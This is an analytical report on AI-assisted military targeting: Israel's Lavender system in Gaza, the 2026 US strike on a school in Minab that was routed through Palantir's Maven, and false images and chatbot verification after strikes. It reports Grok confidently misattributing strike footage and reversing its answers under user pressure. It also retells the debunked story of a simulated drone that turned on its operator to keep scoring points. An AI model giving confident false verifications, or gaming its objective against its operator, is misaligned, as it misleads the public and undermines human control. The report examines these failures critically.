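Automation bias may also have played a part. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when the software kept being right. He also preferred the software because he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Longer reviews by angry or grieving people would not necessarily have been fairer.

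### Software errors, review time and permitted deaths

Accounts of Lavender often do not distinguish the system's errors from commanders' decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept. For instance, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) links "rubber stamp" reviews and the 10% error rate to the high number of civilian casualties without mentioning the limits commanders set on civilian harm.

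At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the first day of the war, the military raised those limits, according to Kingsley and colleagues. It allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said the limit for a senior commander exceeded 100 on several occasions. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully throughout.

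A simple formula separates the causes:

*civilian deaths = strikes × (civilians killed beside each target + share of targets who are civilians)*

Suppose that 1,000 strikes each kill the target and ten civilians. The figure of ten comes from one officer's example of a household, and the real average is unknown.

| What changes | Calculation | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with 10% of targets wrong | 1,000 × (10 + 0.1) | 10,100 |
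| Reviewers catch every wrong name and cancel those strikes | 900 × 10 | 9,000 |
| Stricter limits halve the deaths beside each target | 1,000 × (5 + 0.1) | 5,100 |
| Officers find only a tenth as many targets | 100 × (10 + 0.1) | 1,010 |

With these numbers, perfect software or perfect review would prevent only about a ninth of the deaths. The number of targets and the limit on civilian harm matter much more, and the software probably had its largest effect on the number of targets.

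The attack on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, shows that the looser rules could lead to many deaths even when the target was correctly identified. In 2014, Israel telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before it bombed his home, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning, and the bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother. The 2023 attack came before officers had general approval to act on Lavender's list.

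Even the new limits depended on counting civilians correctly. Kingsley and colleagues report that officers often used a crude statistical model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, estimated from phone use how many residents had left each one, and assumed that people had left every building in a sector at the same rate. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a house in a largely empty neighbourhood while aiming at a tunnel. The model's estimate would have been a handful of people inside, but two survivors said there had been 52, of whom at least 42 died. Lavender does not explain these deaths, because the target was a tunnel and not a person on a list.

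American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so it had little chance of discovering the model's errors. Leveson and colleagues associate this kind of missing feedback with accidents.

The evidence is strongest for looser limits as a cause, since the Times verified the orders with officers who knew their contents. The evidence for hurried review is reasonably good for some units. The software's error rate rests on anonymous accounts of one internal test, and its share of the deaths is unknown. Abraham's sources also disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would place most of it before the general approval. Another said officers began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks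 later.

The Israeli military has argued that its tools "minimised collateral damage", in a statement to the Washington Post that the NZ Herald republished. Even if the tools reduced the harm from individual strikes, total deaths could still have risen if faster analysis led to many more strikes. Israel said it had hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about three times the daily rate of the 2014 war.

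*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) adds that the target lists made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The article also contains evidence that the pressure to bomb did not come from the software. According to a summary by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber (*Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*), Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the military had hit 1,500 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000 and said he did not care about targets. If the report is accurate, heavy bombing might have followed without AI, though the military would have found it harder to present each strike as an attack on a particular militant.

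### Suppliers and inquiries since 2025

In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had been storing a vast collection of intercepted phone calls in Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft said its chief executive had not known what kind of data the unit planned to keep there. In October 2025, +972 Magazine reported that Google and Amazon had agreed to disregard their own terms of service to win an Israeli government cloud contract called Project Nimbus, and had also agreed to tip Israel off if a foreign court demanded its data. The reported Nimbus terms suggest that Google and Amazon gave up some of their power to object to how a customer used their services. None of these reports establishes that the companies ran Lavender or Gospel.

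Official inquiries have moved slowly. By December 2024, a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes, and nobody had been charged. By August 2026, according to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article, the military had examined about 150 cases and no senior officer had stood trial. According to PBS, the military has also opened criminal investigations into the killing of a girl named Hind Rajab and the killing of 15 medics, but neither case concerns the targeting software.

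In Kurz's interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender, which finds that the system violates international humanitarian law. Linking Lavender to particular deaths is much harder, because Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli military had used its tools. Overall casualty figures do not help much, because they include deaths from every kind of attack, with or without AI. This is true of the 83% figure in Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025), which describes leaked Israeli data covering the first 19 months of the war.

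An inquiry could compare Lavender's scores with strike records and with evidence about who the dead were. That evidence would need to come from outside the military. According to TRT Haber's summary, when the military killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist, so its records would not show who had been wrongly marked.

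## The strike on the school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and a US military database still listed it as an IRGC facility. As in Gaza, officers used software to prepare many targets quickly. But the outdated listing was probably in the database years before any AI system used it, and AI's role in the strike is disputed.

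The most detailed public account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, all of whom spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. They said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, which the government has still not publicly accepted.

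Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. The best-supported figure is 156, because it comes with a full breakdown. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children, and Iranian officials have given totals of 168 and 175. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist doubted the early figures and asked what dozens of boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls, and 73 of the 120 pupils in EFE's breakdown were boys. All these figures probably rely partly on Iranian records.

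### A school with a military label

The school was less than 100 yards from the IRGC's naval installation. It lay inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. Bloomberg's reporters found that separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media.

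The label in the US database did not change. The preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) set the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's agency for foreign military intelligence. The New York Times first reported this finding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* attributes the same finding to a person familiar with it, who may also have been one of the newspaper's sources.

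The DIA's priorities may explain why nobody corrected the record. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority. When President Donald Trump made the navy one of the war's main targets, planners needed records that analysts had had little reason to update.

At least one analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The US government therefore had the correct information for about seven years without it reaching the people who chose the targets. Leveson and colleagues would call this a failure of feedback.

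It is less clear what the targeting staff saw. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that they relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2017 and 2018 already show the walls and the playground. Either the staff's images were older than reported and lacked this evidence, or they showed the walls and playground and nobody recognised a school.

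There may also have been warnings closer to the war. In July 2026, CNN cited three sources who described repeated warnings that the military should re-verify outdated intelligence before using it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), senior officials ignored the warnings, and the sources believed that this contributed directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* draws a milder charge from the same CNN report, that the Pentagon delayed a review. Because both articles rely on CNN's report, neither independently confirms the other.

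### How the site became a first-day target

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old label, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

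Each target then had to pass through the military's "kill chain", a sequence of reviews that has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. None of them stopped the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current satellite images with older ones.

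Several people in the chain could therefore have done their jobs properly and still missed the error. A lawyer asked whether an IRGC naval building is a lawful target will probably say yes, and a commander asked whether it matters to the campaign may say the same. Both can answer without checking whether the building still belongs to the IRGC. In the error-passing model, these reviews were closer to rereading the same information than to checking it independently.

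The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, but after deep staffing cuts none of them reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that the lists of potential targets grew by hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. The Post also reported that the school building was on an American target list, according to Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school*. The building may have been added in those weeks, or years earlier, when it was still part of the base. If the report is right, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, and more accurate missile guidance would not have prevented the strike.

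### What Maven did in the campaign

Maven began as a Pentagon project to help analysts search large amounts of video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from employees, and Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026). By 2026 the software combined more than 150 data inputs, and staff could plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging items.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. People involved in the internal inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. They were describing how staff drew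 up the lists, so the figure is not a measure of how long anyone spent on the Minab file.

Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives Claude a larger role, saying it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude helped to find or rank sites that were already in the databases.

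Public evidence shows only that the Minab site was entered into Maven and came out as a recommended target. Nobody has disclosed whether an AI model raised the site's priority, whether the screen showed how old the record was, or whether the software could have accessed a newer image or the analyst's note from 2019. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but the Pentagon has not published their findings.

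Officials involved in the inquiry said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the data, and that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise.

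Some CENTCOM staff may have assumed a record was current because the software gave no alert, but the software was apparently not checking for outdated records. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, because it does not require a wrong output.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had given the software more credit in March. In an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he said people would remember the campaign as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. A company can improve a campaign without being responsible for its customer's data. But if Maven changed how staff chose targets as much as Sankar claimed, an inquiry also has to examine how it changed the way targets were checked.

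### The old database or the new speed

Santoro's *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (2026) makes the clearest case that AI was not the cause. He distinguishes failures of information from failures of the system that processes it. In Minab, he argues, the software correctly processed wrong information, and a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion.

He contrasts this with a case in which fighters unlawfully use one civilian vehicle and software then classifies all similar vehicles as military targets. In that case, the software makes a bad inference from an accurate observation. The two failures need different remedies, since more testing of AI models would not have corrected the DIA's record, and a better database would not stop a model from overgeneralising about vehicles.

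Santoro is probably right about the origin of the error. No published evidence suggests that an AI model misread an image of the school or generated the false military label. The label had been wrong since about 2017 at the latest, and it went uncorrected even though, for most of that time, the military was working at a slower pace than 1,000 strikes a day.

His comparison is too narrow because it assumes that the person would have consulted only the database. The analyst in 2019 noticed the change. Somebody with a spare hour and a reason to doubt the record could also have ordered a new satellite image or searched for the school's website. The useful comparison is with a slower targeting process in which several people can check the record against other sources.

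The opposing argument is that AI removed the step at which a person would have checked the target. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus, accepts that AI's exact role is undisclosed but objects to the Pentagon adopting systems built to shorten human deliberation before the use of force. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-supported decisions. The officials on the internal inquiry also count urgency and overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike.

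But the urgency came from an order, not from the software. Without Maven, CENTCOM might have struck fewer targets on the first day and checked each one more carefully. Or it might have tried to strike just as many, with exhausted staff and even less checking.

Maven could in principle have left more time for verification. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare an old satellite image of a site with a recent one, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Recent images would not always have been available, and many sites would have needed a longer look. Even so, commanders could have assigned staff to do a good part of this work in the hours saved on drawing up lists.

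*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI is one part of a targeting system that also includes people and institutions. This is a better starting point, since the two sides are partly talking about different terms in the error-passing model. The database determined how many errors entered the process, and the pace and quality of review determined how many got through.

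If 1% of 1,000 targets rested on outdated records and a hurried review missed 80% of them, eight would get through. Better record-keeping that halved the number of outdated records would reduce that to four, as would a slower review that missed only 40%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a bad database does not rule out speed as a cause. How much more a slower review would have caught remains in dispute.

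### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The Pentagon probably holds most of the records that would help, including the history of the target's file and any logs of what users opened in Maven.

| Evidence | Would favour the database explanation | Would favour the speed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When staff first approved the site as a target | Years ago, after a full review at a slower pace | In the weeks before the war |
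| What reviewers could see | Only old images, with no sign of their age | A newer image or a date that nobody had time to examine |
| The reported warnings about old intelligence | Officials never passed them to the targeting staff | Officials set them aside to meet the deadline |
| Other targets from the first day | Errors about as common as in slower campaigns | Errors more common, especially among hastily reviewed targets |

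Even complete records could not show for certain what a slower team would have done, but an experiment could give a rough answer. Researchers could disguise the Minab file, mix it with others and give the set to four groups of experienced targeting staff. Two groups would use Maven and two would not, and one group in each pair would have a tight deadline. If all four usually approved the site, Santoro's explanation would look strong. If only the hurried groups approved it, that would suggest the deadline mattered more than the software. A difference between the two unhurried groups would suggest that Maven itself affected the decision.

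The groups would have to work without knowing what the test was about. Every targeting officer has presumably heard of Minab, and anyone who suspected a school was hidden in the files would look more carefully than staff did in February.

### An inquiry without a published report

Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, ordered the investigation, so the command that carried out the strike also commissioned the inquiry into it. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, and he linked the explosion at the school to an American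 attack.

In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. As of 27 November, the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions, EFE reported.

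The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a possible remedy in the House of Representatives' annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin until the report was officially finished, and the committee might not publish it. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release.

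The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It also concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

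The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a computer handled the file. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the US military must take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school, and that it clearly had not. The mission's finding is therefore relevant to American responsibility but does not settle the dispute over AI's role.

Iran has mainly pursued the matter through the courts. A civil case in which victims' families seek compensation from the United States had its first hearing in Tehran on 24 November. According to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), Iran's vice president for legal affairs said that his government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and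 was relaying Iranian state television, so the report is evidence of what Iran claims to have done, not of whether any court will hear the cases.

The military consequences are harder to trace because the United States and Iran were already at war when the missiles hit the school. None of these accounts links any particular Iranian attack to the strike.

### Software that re-examines the intelligence

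After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, checking for facts that would rule it out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Keating writes that the system is meant to do this before it makes a recommendation. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system had already caught some anomalies.

The new functions are close to what some CENTCOM staff had wrongly expected Maven to do in February. Palantir developed them within about seven months, which suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for something similar before the war. It does not prove that these functions would have saved the school.

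The software's value as a check depends largely on which evidence it uses. If it compared the DIA's record only with the old images, the two might match, and it would find nothing wrong. An independent check would need a recent satellite image, the analyst's note from 2019 or public information such as the school's website. Connecting the separate intelligence systems could therefore matter as much as improving the AI.

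No one has published figures on how many anomalies the software has found or missed, or how often it raises a false alarm. Palantir and the Pentagon could run it on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, using only the data available that day, and publish the result. They would also need to test it on outdated records its developers had never seen, because developers who know about the error in the Minab file could easily build a tool that catches it.

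Staff would also need to know what the software cannot detect. Otherwise they may again treat the lack of an alert as proof that a record is current, with better reason than before.

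## False images and false verification after a strike

On the day of the strike, before the public knew about the outdated database entry, people began arguing about who had hit the school in Minab. In the weeks that followed, social media users shared a photograph taken elsewhere, an invented confession and an AI-generated burial scene. A chatbot attributed genuine footage to the wrong country. President Trump blamed Iran for the strike.

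A false account of a strike can make the original error more dangerous even if no commander believes it. It gives the public someone to blame, and people expect their leaders to respond. A leader who repeats it in public cannot correct it later without admitting a mistake, and a rival who knows it is false may think the leader is lying. Biden, Duda and Stoltenberg had not publicly endorsed the Associated Press's false report about Przewodów, so they could contradict it with little political damage.

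### Accepting fakes and rejecting real evidence

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) distinguish believing something false from doubting something true. Most fact-checking deals with the first mistake, but both matter after a strike, because the evidence of a government's error often consists of photos and videos that someone wants to discredit.

| Kind of error | Example from Minab | What can expose it |
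|---|---|---|
| Someone fabricates an image | An AI-generated picture of a burial | Forensic analysis, or the account that first posted it |
| Someone gives a real image a false place or date | A photo from Zanjan, offered as a failed launch beside the school | An earlier copy, or scenery that does not match |
| A chatbot wrongly confirms or rejects an image | Footage of the school, assigned to Pakistan | Comparison with satellite images |
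| Someone dismisses true evidence as fake | A photo of the victims' graves, labelled AI-generated | The original file, or other pictures of the same place |

The fabricated burial scene depicted a real event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced it to an account that acknowledged using AI, but other people shared it as a photograph. Such a fake gives anyone who doubts the deaths a real example of fabrication to cite. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a more deliberate case from Gaza in April 2024. Unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photo of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital, and the altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated.

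Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone who dislikes a genuine picture can call it a fake. Researchers have called this advantage the "liar's dividend" since 2018.

### The first ten days after Minab

Iran blamed the United States and Israel from the start. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that CENTCOM said it was looking into the matter and the Israeli military said it was "not aware" of any operation there. Yet some Pentagon staff already knew that the United States was responsible.

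The first false attributions came from social media accounts that promote restoring Iran's monarchy. They claimed that a failed IRGC rocket had hit the school, and they shared a photo of the supposed launch. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) credits X user Ali Noorani with tracing the photo to Zanjan, about 800 miles from Minab. The photo also showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible in Minab. On 1 March, similar accounts shared a screenshot in which the IRGC appeared to confess. Jasper Nathaniel found that the screenshot came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel.

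The New Lines article is by an investigative journalist who had located the school on the first day. The journalist searched for copies of a video of the aftermath from before 28 February and found none, then compared the trees and the outline of the building with satellite images of the boulevard beside the naval base. The article describes this result and those of two other investigators as independent, although its author finished the work with help from a match that somebody had posted on Telegram. That help matters less than it would with secret intelligence, because anyone can repeat the comparison.

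Locating the school did not show who had hit it. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) traces the evidence that followed. On 5 March, Reuters reported that the US military's own initial inquiry pointed to US forces. The same day, the New York Times used satellite images, verified videos and official statements about US operations to conclude that American forces had probably carried out the strike. CNN published a similar analysis the next day. On 7 March, Trump told reporters, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran," and cited the inaccuracy of Iranian weapons.

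On 8 March, the investigative group Bellingcat published its analysis of a video from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency. The video showed a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Bellingcat matched the walls, trees, power poles and cables in the video to satellite images, used shadows to check the time of day and looked for signs of AI generation. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump responded on 9 March that other countries, including Iran, had them too, but no US official offered evidence for this claim, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

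| False claim | When it appeared | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed IRGC rocket hit the school | 28 February | Noorani traced the photo | Two days at most |
| The IRGC confessed | 1 March | Nathaniel traced the screenshot | About a day |
| The video came from Pakistan or Afghanistan | 28 February to 1 March | Chandra compared the answers with the school's location | One or two days |
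| The photo of the graves was AI-generated | Early March | Later checks confirmed the photo | Unclear |
| Iran fired the missile | 7 March | Press analyses had already contradicted it | No official correction by September |

The anonymous stories were discredited within days, but President Trump's claim was much harder to correct. He gradually changed it instead of withdrawing it. On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is consistent with the idea that leaders find it harder to back down after making a public statement, but does not prove it. Officials also said they could not comment during an investigation, which would have delayed a correction anyway. On 9 March, Trump had promised to accept whatever the Pentagon's report showed, which gave him a way to back down, but the Pentagon has not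 published the report.

US officials mostly disputed who was responsible rather than whether the pictures were real. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected the investigators' methods, saying on 10 March that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

When Iran's foreign minister posted a photo of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, which left many people ready to doubt the state even when it was right.

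A journalist quoted by Fox News also argued that the number of graves did not match the reported deaths. Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026) counted 77 finished graves and at least 23 in progress in photos released on 3 March. The photos cannot establish the death toll because people were still digging when they were taken.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

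Many people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, where the Minab footage came from. Chandra documents three incompatible answers within about a day. Grok first identified the video as the aftermath of a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked different. When another user objected, its answer was that the videos were identical and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. Other users got an answer that placed the video in Kabul in 2021, and later ones got the correct answer, Minab.

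The first two answers were *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Grok's wrong answers sounded as confident as its right one, so users could not tell them apart by tone.

Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* adds that Grok placed the photo of the graves in Jakarta. Grok's answers also varied by language. When asked in English about a fake video of missiles raining down, it described real Iranian strikes on Israel. When asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that the model guesses at a picture's content partly from the words in the question. He recommends asking it only to describe what is visible.

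Some of these errors may have started with other users. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites a finding by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that Grok's answer about Kabul seemed to reflect false claims already circulating on X. Users can also pick up errors from Grok. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* reports that in 2025 Grok wrongly dated a new photo of a malnourished child in Gaza to 2016, and people then cited its answer as evidence that the photo was old. A rumour and a chatbot's answer can therefore seem to confirm each other when one has only repeated the other.

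Accurate news reports do not always help verify footage of a strike. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv that Grok repeatedly accepted as real, citing outlets such as CNN and CBS News. Their reporting was accurate, but it was not evidence that this video was genuine.

These cases show how chatbot checks fail, but they are weak evidence of the overall error rate because fact-checkers chose them for being failures. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok may therefore be nearly as consistent as a human checker on ordinary posts. Checking is harder in the first hours of a war, when the software can find little reliable reporting.

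Wack and Warren also studied 47,899 requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, and the sample ended on the day of the Minab strike, but the result suggests that people often question accurate posts.

X's other correction system, Community Notes, is poorly suited to this problem. Volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X could not show any of them to the public. Someone who had verified the photo of the Minab graves could have added notes to the posts that called it fake, but could not have put a confirmation under the photo itself. X says in its documentation that it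 plans to change this rule.

### False claims in the fighting of May 2025

Researchers had measured some of the false claims in an earlier conflict, between India and Pakistan. On 7 May 2025, India launched missiles at targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir the month before. The fighting lasted about four days.

RNZ (2025) reported that an AI-generated picture of the stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins received millions of views. A deepfake video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, confirmed to the publication BOOM that the video was fake, but Grok had told a user there was no evidence that it was AI-generated. Not all the falsehoods involved AI. People in Pakistan passed off a photo of a MiG-29 that crashed in 2021 as a downed Indian Rafale (Inforrm, 2025). Debunking the photo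 does not settle whether India lost a Rafale.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, analysed 1,200 posts on four platforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, the group found 437 posts with misinformation on X, only 73 (17%) of which carried a Community Note. The Economic Times' *Operation Social Media* reports that 179 came from verified accounts, including those of politicians and retired officers. Fact-checkers told the Reuters Institute that Indian television channels also broadcast many falsehoods (*Truth is the casualty*).

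Some of the people spreading the claims had little interest in corrections. Inforrm reports that Indian users called on others to amplify any news that hurt Pakistan, true or false, and to suppress even true news that hurt India.

Most of this evidence measures circulation, and none of it shows an effect on a commander. View counts do not show whether viewers believed a post. The Center's announcement, *New Report* (2025), states that the falsehoods "intensified bilateral tensions", but a count of posts cannot establish that. Both air forces had their own records of which aircraft had returned, but false claims of victory could still have mattered by raising public expectations or making a later admission harder. Proving that they did would require records of meetings or testimony from people who attended them.

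The clearest documented decision was to block news outlets. The Indian and Pakistani governments both did this and said they were fighting disinformation and hate speech, according to OONI's *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict*. Blocking an entire outlet also cuts off any accurate reporting it carries.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that disinformation and synthetic media can weaken the shared facts on which crisis communication depends. They reason from past cases and judge the direction of such effects but not their size. The testimony about civilians is more direct. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians distrusted both their own government and Israel's evacuation warnings, while AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones. Their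 account is not a survey, but it describes people deciding whether to leave home before a bombing, a decision that false images could easily affect.

### The drone that never killed its operator

In 2023, news outlets around the world reported an AI failure that had not happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who oversaw AI testing for the US Air Force, had told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator ordered it to spare some sites. After the story spread, the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and been describing a thought experiment.

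The story was believable because it came from a senior officer with relevant expertise. Every article that repeated it relied on that one source. The scenario illustrates a real problem in AI research, where a system may pursue its score in ways its designers did not want. But it is not evidence that a military drone has ever behaved like this, even in a simulation.

### What public evidence can correct

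The Minab investigations are good evidence that outsiders can now quickly challenge a false official account. Investigators had physical evidence as well as satellite images and video. On 9 March, the New York Times identified missile fragments carrying a US Defense Department code. It matched parts to remnants photographed earlier in Yemen, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*.

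The video and the photos of the fragments came from Iranian media, which had an interest in blaming the United States, so comparing them with satellite images and an outside database was important. The video showed a missile hitting the area beside the school while smoke was already rising nearby, but it did not show the school being hit. Bellingcat inferred that the school had been hit in the same attack. Satellite images support this inference because they show signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that includes the school.

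Satellite images can be faked. Wirtschafter writes in *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* that social media users shared fabricated satellite images during the war, supposedly showing damage to American bases in the Gulf. A dated image obtained from the satellite's operator is much stronger evidence than a copy on X.

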